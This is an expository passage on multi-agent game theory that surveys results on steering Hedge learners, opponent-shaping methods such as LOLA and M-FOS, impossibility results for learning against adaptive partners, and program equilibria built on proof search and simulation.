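The joint problem can also be converted exactly into a problem for one planner without letting the agents communicate. The planner optimises over policies by choosing in advance how each agent will react to whatever it privately observes. However, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, distinguishes reductions that make a problem easier to solve from those that only relabel the difficulty. In this reduction, the planner must track a probability for every combination of the true state and what each agent may have seen. After each agent has heard ten growls, the tiger game has 2 × 1,024 × 1,024, or about two million, such combinations.

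### A policy against a learner

An opponent who learns also makes Alice's choices depend on one another, because what she does now changes how he behaves later. One of the most common learning rules is *Hedge*, also called multiplicative weights. If Bob uses Hedge, he scores each of his moves by the total it would have earned him against everything Alice has done so far. He gives a move with score *S* a weight of *e*^(η*S*), and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to their weights. The *learning rate* η controls how strongly he reacts to differences in score.

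Suppose Bob uses Hedge in the checking game with η = 0.1. Working gains 2 points on shirking each time Alice checks and loses 1 each time she trusts him. If she best-responds to his current probabilities, she trusts him whenever he is more likely to work than to shirk, and checks otherwise. This keeps the two scores close, so he works about half the time and she gets about 2 a round.

She does much better by steering him. If she checks in each of the first 30 rounds, working leads by 60 points and Bob works more than 99 per cent of the time. After that, she can trust him twice for every check and keep the lead roughly constant. Over 1,000 rounds she averages about 3.6 a round, close to the 3.67 she could get by commitment.

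Finding a good way to steer is easy here, but not in general. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time method for choosing moves against Hedge will in some games fall short of the best sequence by at least a fixed amount per round, however long the game lasts. This holds even though Alice knows both players' payoffs and Bob's exact learning rule.

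*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to any deterministic learner that gives little probability to moves whose scores have fallen far enough behind. It also let Alice randomise in every round. Randomising made the best commitment easy to compute in a single round, but it does not remove the difficulty here.

Their proof uses the opposite of the friendship puzzle, in which the task is to find a large group of people who are all strangers to one another. For each person, Bob has a move that can earn Alice money, and she has one move that activates it and another that harvests it. He also has an alarm for every pair of people who know each other. The scores in one version run as follows:

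1. Alice spends a long opening phase lowering the score of each of Bob's money moves to −100 and of each alarm to −150.
2. She activates one person 150 times, which raises that person's money move to 50. It is now Bob's highest-scoring move, so he plays it.
3. She harvests the person 50 times and earns about 1 each time. Each harvest lowers the score by 1, so it ends at zero.
4. She moves on to someone else. If this person is a stranger to everyone she has already activated, the same steps work again.

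If she activates two people who know each other, both sets of activations raise their alarm to −150 + 150 + 150 = 150. Bob then plays the alarm instead of the money move, and Alice earns nothing from harvesting. Her income therefore depends on how large a group of strangers she can find. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that any sufficiently profitable sequence of moves reveals such a group, even if it mixes the steps together.

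Bob's learning rule fits in one line and Alice knows it completely, so the difficulty of her task doesn't come from tracking his thoughts. The rule is a policy, since it specifies what he will do after every history. Alice's best sequence of moves is therefore both a best response to that policy and the policy that does best when his reactions are taken into account. The two approaches are the same problem here, so she can't avoid the difficulty by switching between them. Best-responding to his probabilities one round at a time takes less computation, but in the checking game it loses her almost half her payoff.

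In zero-sum games, this easier alternative is nearly the best Alice can do. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider any *no-regret* learner, meaning that Bob's average payoff falls short of what his best single move would have earned by an amount that shrinks towards zero. If Alice best-responds to his probabilities in each round, she always gets at least the *value* of the game, which is the average she can guarantee against a perfect opponent. No policy can earn her much more than that on average over a long game, because Bob loses whatever she gains, and his regret limits his losses beyond the value.

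Steering is also manageable when there are few moves. A Hedge learner's probabilities depend only on how often Alice has made each move, not in what order. With two moves and 1,000 rounds, there are about 500,000 combinations of round number and count, so she can work backwards through all of them. With eleven moves, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of counts after 1,000 rounds. The hardness proofs therefore use games in which the number of moves grows with the number of rounds.

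Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010), in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*, use a similar shortcut against a learner who best-responds to the frequencies of all Alice's past moves. When each player has two possible moves, one number describes the learner's beliefs, and their method finds a plan in polynomial time.

They also consider learners with short memories. In one example, each player picks 1 or 2. Alice wins 2 points from Bob if they differ, loses 1 if both pick 1, and loses 2 if both pick 2. Bob remembers her last two moves and best-responds to their frequencies. If she repeats the pattern 1, 1, 2, he picks 1 after seeing two 1s and 2 otherwise, so she wins 2 points every round. In equilibrium she would average only 2/7 of a point. The number of possible memories doubles with each extra move he remembers.

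Assos and colleagues list other cases that researchers have solved efficiently, including some auction, contract and persuasion problems, where the game has a helpful structure. The problem is also easy if Bob's learning rate is zero, because he then never reacts to Alice's actions.

### What Alice still has to know about Bob

To compare policies by their results, Alice has to predict those results. In the checking game, she needs to know Bob's payoffs and assume that he sees her policy and responds to it. She doesn't need to know how he works out his response, so advocates of policy choice are right that her model of him can be much simpler than his cognition.

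But the best commitment is sensitive to mistakes in that model, because it leaves Bob indifferent between working and shirking. If shirking unnoticed is worth 3.1 to him instead of 3, checking a third of the time no longer deters him, and Alice gets 0.33 instead of 3.67. Checking 40 per cent of the time would lower her payoff by only 0.07 if her estimate was right, and would keep him working as long as shirking unnoticed was worth less than 3.33 to him.

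As in Chicken, she may also be wrong about whether he responds at all. Suppose he sees her policy and responds to it with probability *p*, and otherwise shirks whatever she does. Checking a third of the time is then worth 0.33 + 3.33*p* to her, and always checking is worth 1 + 2*p*. Checking a third of the time, the apparently optimal commitment, is therefore better only if *p* is above 1/2.

Alice doesn't need to predict Bob's reaction if one designer writes both players' policies and can be sure that they will follow them. Bernstein and colleagues study this situation, where the remaining difficulty is the computation. Alice can also do without a model of Bob if she settles for a guarantee. If she always checks, she gets at least 1 whatever he does, but to count on more she has to assume something about how he will react.

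## Can agents learn good policies without modelling the other's reasoning?

Alice could also learn how Bob reacts by playing him many times and keeping only what works. The simplest version of this fails badly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers have since built learners that do much better, and some need to know very little about Bob.

### Treating the other player as fixed

With simple payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. Two cooperators therefore get 1 point each per round, and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2.

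A *naive learner* treats the other player's current policy as a fixed part of its environment. If Alice is naive, she repeatedly makes whichever small change to her policy would raise her payoff against Bob's current one. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability *x* after she cooperates and *y* after she defects. By cooperating once, she loses 1 point now and gains 2(*x* − *y*) on average in the next round. If she hardly discounts the future, she gains from cooperating only when *x* − *y* is above 1/2. If *x* and *y* start as random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of this is one in eight. Otherwise she learns to defect, and Bob usually does too, for the same reason.

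If Alice played tit-for-tat, Bob would learn to cooperate. But a naive Alice wouldn't choose tit-for-tat for this reason, because she calculates as if Bob will never learn.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran this experiment 50 times in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Each policy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They subtracted 2 from the payoffs above, so mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. The naive learners ended with an average payoff of −1.98, which means they almost always defected.

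### When the payoff depends on the policy itself

Learning by trial and error can also go wrong when the other party reacts to Alice's policy without doing any learning itself. Many standard learning programs are *value-based*, meaning that they estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied such learners in problems where the reward for an action also depends on the learner's policy. In their everyday example, people who know that a self-driving car always drives cautiously may cut it off more often, so caution works less well than it did in a trial where nobody knew the car's policy.

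In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will take only the opaque box. Taking one box earns 10*p* on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10*p*. Since taking both earns 5 more whatever *p* is, a learner that compares actions and keeps exploring can settle only on taking both, which earns it 5. But a policy of taking one box with probability *p* earns 5 + 5*p* on average, so an agent that always took one box would get 10.

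Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose every action is the best available given that the agent has that policy. When the other player is a copy with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both copies cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* − 1 and defecting earns 2*p*. The learner can therefore settle only on defection, even though the policy as a whole earns *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1.

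Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a man chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows his policy, goes to each city with the same probability as he does. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that almost always picks the action with the highest estimated value can't mix evenly, so it can't settle. In a similar problem with unequal payoffs, learners that chose more randomly usually reached the right mixture if they reduced the randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem in which even these learners never settle.

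One suggested remedy for the difficulty of best-responding to a complicated agent is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of actions, though it was left open how practical this would be. Opponent shaping applies a similar idea to games in which the other player learns.

### Looking one learning step ahead

The learner that Foerster and colleagues proposed, known as LOLA, judges its policy by how well it will do after the other player has taken one naive learning step. Let θ_A and θ_B be the lists of numbers that define Alice's and Bob's policies, and let *V*_A and *V*_B be their expected payoffs. The symbol ∇_A means the direction in which a small change to θ_A raises a quantity fastest, and ∇_B means the same for θ_B. If Bob learns naively at rate η, his next step is η∇_B *V*_B. LOLA then changes Alice's policy by:

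δ ∇_A *V*_A + δη (∇_B *V*_A)ᵀ ∇_A ∇_B *V*_B

Here δ is Alice's own step size. The first term is an ordinary naive step, and the second combines how much Alice would gain from a change in Bob's policy with how much her policy affects the direction in which he learns.

Suppose, for example, that Bob cooperates half the time whatever happens, and Alice cooperates half the time after he cooperates and half the time after he defects. For long-run average payoffs, the formula's naive term lowers both of her probabilities at a rate of 1/2. The second term raises her probability of cooperating after he cooperates at a rate of 4η, and lowers her probability of cooperating after he defects at the same rate. If η is 1/2, the first probability rises at a rate of 1.5 and the second falls at a rate of 2.5, which moves Alice towards tit-for-tat. Once her two probabilities are more than 1/2 apart, Bob's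 own naive steps move him towards cooperation.

In the full game, two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent. They did somewhat worse, averaging −1.17, when they had to estimate the directions from sampled games. Foerster and colleagues also matched different learners against each other, including a *second-order* version of LOLA that assumes the other player uses LOLA. Alice's average comes first in each cell.

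| | Bob: naive | Bob: LOLA | Bob: second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **Alice: LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

Whichever of these learners Bob uses, Alice does better with LOLA than with naive learning. If she uses LOLA, Bob gets −1.04 by using it too and only −1.17 with the second-order version, so the extra level of modelling leaves him worse off. This resembles the small gains from deep modelling in rock-paper-scissors. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only learners that improve by small steps, and they thought an opponent using a wider search might exploit LOLA.

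Alice can use LOLA without knowing how Bob thinks, but she needs his payoffs, his learning rule and the exact numbers that define his policy. Foerster and colleagues removed the last requirement by having Alice estimate his policy from his moves. They tested this in the Coin Game, where a red player and a blue player collect coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. With LOLA, about 80 per cent of the coins that players took were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's policies.

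Two LOLA learners also model each other wrongly, since each assumes the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each learner expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA learners can therefore move away from policies where ordinary learning would have been stable. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA, a successor that works more reliably with neural networks but still looks only a few learning steps ahead.

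### Choosing a policy for each game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know Bob's learning rule. Its method, M-FOS, treats each complete game as one move in a larger game. Before each game, Alice looks at the policies that she and Bob used last time, or at a record of their moves, and chooses her next policy. After the game, Bob updates his policy using his own learning rule. In the small games, one run of the larger game lasts 100 of these updates, and Alice's reward is her total over the run. She improves her way of choosing policies by trial and error over many runs.

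Alice is literally optimising over policies. She doesn't need a formula for Bob's learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), which simplifies the method for larger games, explains that she learns to influence him by observing how his play changes from one game to the next. The earlier proofs that steering a learner can be intractable concern the worst case in games with many moves, whereas each player here has only two moves.

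Against naive learners, M-FOS learned *extortion*, a strategy that fixes the ratio between the two players' gains. Suppose Alice keeps her average payoff at three times Bob's, with the payoffs given at the start of this section. If Bob always cooperates, she defects in two of every seven rounds, so she averages 9/7 (about 1.29) and he averages 3/7 (about 0.43). Bob would get more if she were fair, but he would get 0 if both defected, so a naive Bob learns to cooperate. M-FOS also learned to exploit LOLA.

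Two M-FOS learners avoid the endless regress in which each models how the other models its learning, because each learns by trial and error in the larger game. But this learning is unstable and depends heavily on where the players start, so Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS against naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS learners. The resulting learners cooperated with each other and scored higher than two LOLA learners did. As *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes, M-FOS tends to exploit naive learners and to reciprocate when it trains against itself, so whether Bob gets a fair deal depends on whether he can shape Alice too.

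### Preparing for the best reply

LOLA and POLA look only a few learning steps ahead, so a Bob who keeps learning for longer may find a way to exploit them. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) instead trains Alice against a "detective", a network that takes her policy as an input and learns to give the best reply to it. Alice is then in the same position as the employer in the checking game, and she adjusts her policy in the direction that makes the detective's replies better for her.

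In the Coin Game, the detective tests Alice by simulating a few moves from the current position, without studying how her network works. For each action it could take, it estimates how well it would do if it took that action and then moved at random against her.

Aghajohari and colleagues compared their agent with POLA by using a search program to approximate the best reply to each. The search program cooperated fully with their agent, but it got more from POLA by defecting than it would have by cooperating. In play against itself, their agent scored 0.33, close to the 0.34 that two players get by always cooperating, while POLA scored 0.23. But POLA retaliated more strongly against a player who always defected, scoring −0.03 to their agent's −0.11. These results come from only three training runs of their agent and six of POLA. The researchers could not match the search program against itself,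 because that would have started the same endless loop as in Matching Pennies.

The agent learned to cooperate with itself only when its training also included play against its own policy. In symmetric games such as these, this self-play has the same effect as training two players who share their rewards. Without it, the agent learned policies resembling extortion. In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it defected first and then copied the other player's moves, whereas with self-play it learned ordinary tit-for-tat. Preparing for a best reply was therefore not enough to make copies cooperate, which took something closer to choosing a joint policy.

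### Learning from a variety of partners

Alexander Meulemans and several co-authors later proposed learning-aware policy gradients. Like M-FOS, this method learns over a period long enough to include many of the other player's updates, and it does not need derivatives of the other's learning. They also proposed an explanation for why shaping leads to cooperation. A learner that can shape others benefits from extorting naive learners, but when two such learners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. A population therefore needs both naive learners, which make extortion worth learning, and other shapers, which turn extortion into cooperation.

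*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could happen without separate naive and shaping learners. The agents were small recurrent neural networks, which take in a game's history one round at a time. Each game was 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given at the start of this section. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against a *tabular* agent, which never learned and had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents which kind they were facing.

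An agent in this pool has to work out during the game how its partner behaves. It does this by *in-context learning*, in which the network's behaviour changes as it sees more of the game but its weights stay the same. Training changes the weights only between games.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. A2C adjusts the network directly towards actions that led to better results. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they developed, trains a network to predict the game and uses the predictions to choose better actions. Agents trained with the mixed partners learned to cooperate with each other under both methods.

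They then changed the training in two ways:

- *No tabular partners.* Agents that trained only against another learning agent ended in mutual defection.
- *Known partners.* Weis and colleagues gave each agent the exact policy of any tabular partner, and a signal that identified any learning partner. These agents also ended in mutual defection.

In the second case, knowing more about Bob made the outcome worse for both players. The agents no longer had to work out whom they were facing, so they had no reason to learn to adapt during the game. Presumably an agent could then use an inflexible policy against every learning partner, and the partner could not shape its behaviour.

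Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained PPI agents only against tabular partners, and the agents learned to find good responses within a single game. They next froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, taking a larger share of the rewards by exploiting its readiness to adapt. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then across them.

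The A2C agents were less reliable in the last stage. They moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random starting point. The A2C agent that trained against a frozen partner also seemed to have found a complicated trick rather than ordinary extortion.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could lead large language models to cooperate, since these models also learn in context and train on varied behaviour. Their own evidence comes from small networks in one game with two moves. They cite two 2025 papers that apply opponent shaping to language models. *Opponent shaping in LLM agents* by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trains agents across several of the other player's updates, as M-FOS does, and *Learning robust social strategies with large language models* by Piche and colleagues estimates the effect of the other player's learning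 step, as LOLA does.

### Is there an opponent model after all?

The PPI agents have a model of Bob. Their network predicts the agent's next observation (which includes Bob's latest move), reward and action. Before each move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead for each action, then gives more weight to the actions that turn out better. Weis and colleagues first trained the network on 200,000 games between random tabular agents.

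This is a model of Bob's behaviour. It has no separate components for his beliefs, aims or learning rule, although the network may represent some of these if they help it predict his moves. The agent doesn't have to decide how many levels of belief to include, because it learns from games that already include Bob's reactions.

The A2C agents have no component that predicts Bob's moves. Their network takes the history as input and outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. But to respond well to different partners, the network must retain some information that distinguishes them, and whether that counts as an opponent model is partly a matter of definition. The agents still learned to cooperate without anyone building in a theory of how Bob reasons, and their networks were far too small to reproduce elaborate reasoning.

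Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Weis and colleagues define a *predictive equilibrium* as a state in which each agent's model predicts the games as well as it can, given the policies the agents derive from their models. If the predictions are perfect, the result is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium, which Meulemans and colleagues defined for embedded Bayesian agents. But the models only need to be right about what actually happens. Two agents could both defect forever because each wrongly expects the worst possible result from cooperating, and neither would see any evidence of the mistake.

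### Partners that defeat every learner

The no-regret learners described earlier judge how well Alice has learned by comparing her score with what she would have scored by playing differently while Bob's moves stayed the same. Suppose Alice defects for 100 rounds against tit-for-tat. Bob cooperates once and then defects 99 times, so she gets 2 points. Cooperating every time against those same moves would have given her 1 − 99 = −98, so she has no regret by this standard.

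*Policy regret* compares Alice's result with what she would have got if she had followed another policy from the start and Bob had reacted to it. If she had always cooperated, he would have too, and she would have got 100 points. Her policy regret for not cooperating is therefore 98. This measure is more relevant when Bob adapts, but it is much harder to keep small, because Alice never sees how he would have reacted to the other policy.

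Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, studied what they call adaptive regret, a version of this measure for endless games. They begin with a Bob who never forgives. Suppose Alice chooses left or right in each round, and each player gets 2 if Bob matches her. Bob can also choose a safe move, which always gives 1. One possible Bob plays left until Alice first plays right, then plays safe for ever. Another does the same with left and right swapped. Whichever side Alice plays first, one of these Bobs would play safe from then on. If she picks a side by coin toss and keeps to it, her expected average is 1.5 against either Bob, half a point less than the best she could have done.

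A cooperative partner might forgive early mistakes, so Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners that are *open-ended*. Whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to one action for ever, her long-run average payoff depends only on which action she chooses. They proved that for every learning method, there is an open-ended partner against which it does worse than the best fixed action.

The proof uses a game with *N* actions, in which Alice gets 1 if she and Bob choose the same action and 0 otherwise. There are two main cases:

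- *Alice eventually settles on one action.* Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly settled. After that, he matches her whenever she repeats one particular action, and otherwise continues at random. He picks an action that she was unlikely to settle on. With ten actions, she will probably average 0.1 when she could have had 1.
- *Alice never stops switching.* Each time she tries an action, Bob plays at random for longer than she is likely to persist. Only then would he start to match her. She could have had 1 by persisting with any action, but she almost never sees a sign of this.

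A method may do either, depending on chance, which reduces the guaranteed loss. With *N* actions, Alice loses at least about ½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N*)² per round with at least one open-ended partner. This bound is 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as *N* grows.

Methods that do guarantee low policy regret rely on a stronger assumption about Bob: if Alice sticks with an action for some fixed time, her average payoff will be close to its long-run value, whatever happened before. Even a simple learner can violate this. Suppose Bob best-responds to the frequencies of all Alice's past moves, and she has played left 1,000 times. He won't start matching her on the right until she has played right more than 1,000 times, so a trial of 500 rounds would wrongly suggest that right is worthless. The trial she needs gets longer as they play more rounds, so no fixed length is always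 enough.

The theorem is a worst-case result, like the earlier ones about logic puzzles and examinations. Loftin and Oliehoek choose Bob's strategy with full knowledge of Alice's learning method and ignore his payoffs. For some of Alice's methods, no computer could carry out Bob's strategy. They leave open whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable, open-ended partner. However, if Alice's method is computable and certain never to stop switching, a computable Bob can defeat it.

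### What the successful experiments assume

The shaping experiments do not contradict this theorem, because they restrict what Bob can be like.

| Method | What it needs from Bob | Partners in training |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | His payoffs, his learning rule, and his policy or an estimate of it | Another LOLA learner |
| M-FOS | His policies or moves over many games | Naive learners, then M-FOS learners |
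| Best Response Shaping | His payoffs, and that he finds a good reply | The detective and the agent's own policy |
| Weis and colleagues' agents | His moves so far in the game | Random tabular agents and similar learners |

M-FOS and the agents of Weis and colleagues also depend on being able to start again. In M-FOS, each run begins with new policies, so if Alice drives one Bob into permanent defection, she can try something else with the next. Weis and colleagues' agents start a new game every 100 rounds. Loftin and Oliehoek instead give Alice one endless game against a single Bob. An unforgiving Bob can make the consequences of her first mistake permanent, and even a forgiving one can keep her from discovering what he would have done if she had played differently.

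Restarts help only if the next Bob resembles the previous ones. An agent that has learned to reciprocate with tabular partners and other learners isn't guaranteed to do well against a Bob who hides his response behind a combination lock. A broader range of training partners would cover more cases, but it would still act like a prior, since the agent learns to expect the kinds of behaviour it has seen.

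Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting Bob in another way, by assuming that he adapts only when he has a reason to. Bob might use the simplest policy that is a best response to his beliefs about Alice. If he is certain that she will always play left, he has no reason to add a threat to play safe if she ever plays right. If he thinks left and right are equally likely, it makes sense for him to watch and adapt. Another possibility is to limit how many levels deep he reasons about her. Either assumption would rule out many of the partners that defeat Alice, but both are assumptions about how Bob reasons. Loftin and Oliehoek left finding a learner that can use them to future work.

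## Will separately chosen policies fit together?

Alice could assume less about Bob if she could read his policy before they played. StrivingForLegibility's logical handshake depends on this and on both programs choosing the same joint policy.

### Matching the text

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs that can read each other's code, where neither author gains by switching programs alone. His program for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two authors who submit it get 3 each. If Alice submits it and Bob submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that two other researchers had already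 described such a program in the 1980s.

Comparing two texts takes very little work, however long Bob's program would take to run. But the comparison doesn't detect cooperative programs with a different text. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. The programmers therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, so they are hardly choosing their policies separately.

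Exact matching can also enforce a lopsided bargain. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate a theorem of Tennenholtz's that resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. A program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could achieve by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least their minmax payoff. For example, Alice's program might cooperate 60 per cent of the time and require Bob's to always cooperate. She averages 3.8 and he averages 1.8, which is still more than the 1 he would get by refusing.

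### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could cooperate with programs whose code differed from its own. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let *A* be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates and *B* the statement that Bob's does.

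1. The code shows that a proof of *B* makes *A* true, and that a proof of *A* makes *B* true.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would provide a proof of each.
3. So it is provable that if there is a proof of "*A* and *B*", then *A* and *B* are true.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also kept the agent off the bridge in Troll Bridge, there is therefore a proof of "*A* and *B*".
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

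FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it considers, so no computer could run it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that the result still holds when proof length is limited. Its programs consider proofs of up to *k* + *G*(*ℓ*) characters, where *ℓ* is the length of the other program and *G* is an allowance that grows with it. If *k* is large enough and *G* grows fast enough, two such programs cooperate even if they are written in different languages. With an efficient proof system, *G*(*ℓ*) = 7*ℓ*² is enough, which allows an extra seven million characters for a program of 1,000 characters.

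Alice's limit depends on the length of Bob's program, not on how long it runs. But finding the proof is hard, because the number of possible texts multiplies with each extra character. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call the search impractical, and work out what such programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

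Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues compare a length-limited FairBot, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). When CupodBot meets itself, the same argument yields a proof that both copies defect, even though its rule sounds more generous.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The swap turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, since that would require a proof of the false statement that the other program cooperates. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

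| | Bob: DupocBot | Bob: CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Alice: CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Two authors who both hope for cooperation could therefore choose programs that don't fit together, simply because they start from different assumptions about strangers.

FairBot also cooperates when Bob would cooperate whatever it did, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues corrected this with PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

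The case is harder when Bob's program cooperates only because its own search has failed. Suppose it searches for a proof that Alice's program is CupodBot, and cooperates if it finds none. It will cooperate with DupocBot, but to verify this, DupocBot needs a proof, within its own length limit, that Bob's search will find nothing. Duclaux and colleagues could not establish whether a short enough proof exists, and they traced the question to an unsolved problem in logic.

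They did show that a proof of this kind won't always fit within a program's limit. One example is a program that cooperates with itself if it finds a proof that it defects, and otherwise defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. It therefore defects, but no proof of this fits within its limit.

### Running the other program

Alice's program could instead run Bob's program and copy its move. Two programs that do this would run each other for ever, but Oesterheld published a simple way to stop them in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its move. Eventually one of the nested runs cooperates without starting another, and each run above it copies that move.

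If ε is 5 per cent, two such programs start 19 further runs on average. If Bob always defects, he gets 5 in the 5 per cent of cases where Alice's program doesn't run his, and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.2. He would get 3 by cooperating, so he has no reason to defect.

Alice can use this method on a program that nobody understands, including a neural network, because her program runs Bob's in full and she doesn't have to interpret it. But the longer Bob's program takes to choose a move, the longer hers takes. If both programs copy each other and compute for an hour in every run, a decision takes about twenty hours on average. Oesterheld suggests a shortcut for simple cases, in which the program would detect that both sides are only copying each other and skip the intermediate runs.

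With three players, each simulation may start two more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. A program could simulate only one of the other players, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong player. For example, Bob may defect in the simulation only to punish Carol for defecting.

Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program simulates every player in a series of imagined earlier rounds, and the list fixes the number of rounds, so the process always ends. These programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than their minmax payoff. Without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

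Oesterheld's program also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, since it copies their move. Oesterheld is not sure this is a mistake. Bob might have chosen his program at random from a list. The first program on the list always cooperates, and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. If Alice's program exploits the first program, the second won't cooperate with it.

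Programs that use proof work well with programs that use simulation. Suppose Alice's program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, Bob's program will too". Bob uses Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates without looking at Alice's program or simulates hers and copies its action. The statement is then easy to prove, so both cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives this kind of argument. But neither program can cooperate reliably with Tennenholtz's, which defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

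All these methods let Alice see Bob's whole program. Duclaux and colleagues also studied what happens when she sees only part of it. They proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other program sees, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. For example, suppose Alice can only test Bob's program in practice games, and the program can distinguish these from the real game. Bob can then submit a program that cooperates in practice and defects in the real game.

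### Two standards in Chicken

Even if Alice and Bob can read each other's programs perfectly, they may disagree about which joint policy is best. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni separates the problem of agreeing to aim for an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else from the problem of agreeing on which such outcome to choose. Agents may be able to solve the first problem and still insist on different outcomes.

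In Chicken, a shared signal can divide the total payoff of 6 in many ways. Suppose Alice's rule picks the even mix, which gives each driver 3, while Bob's rule picks a mix in which he goes Straight three times in four, which gives Alice 2 and him 4. Both mixes have the same total, so maximising the total doesn't determine which one to use. If the author of a total-maximising rule counts Bob's payoffs double because he is in more of a hurry, the maximum is reached when Bob goes Straight every time.

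The two programs therefore can't complete a handshake, and both use StrivingForLegibility's fallback. As before, Alice limits Bob to 2.5 by going Straight half the time. Bob limits Alice to 1.5, half a point less than she would have got from his mix, by going Straight 70 per cent of the time. If she always goes Straight, she gets 5 in the 30 per cent of cases where he swerves, which averages 1.5.

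Each fallback suits an opponent who always goes Straight, but here the two fallbacks meet.

| Outcome | Probability | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go Straight | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Alice goes Straight | 0.15 | 5 | 1 |
| Only Bob goes Straight | 0.35 | 1 | 5 |
| Both swerve | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1.4** | **2.2** |

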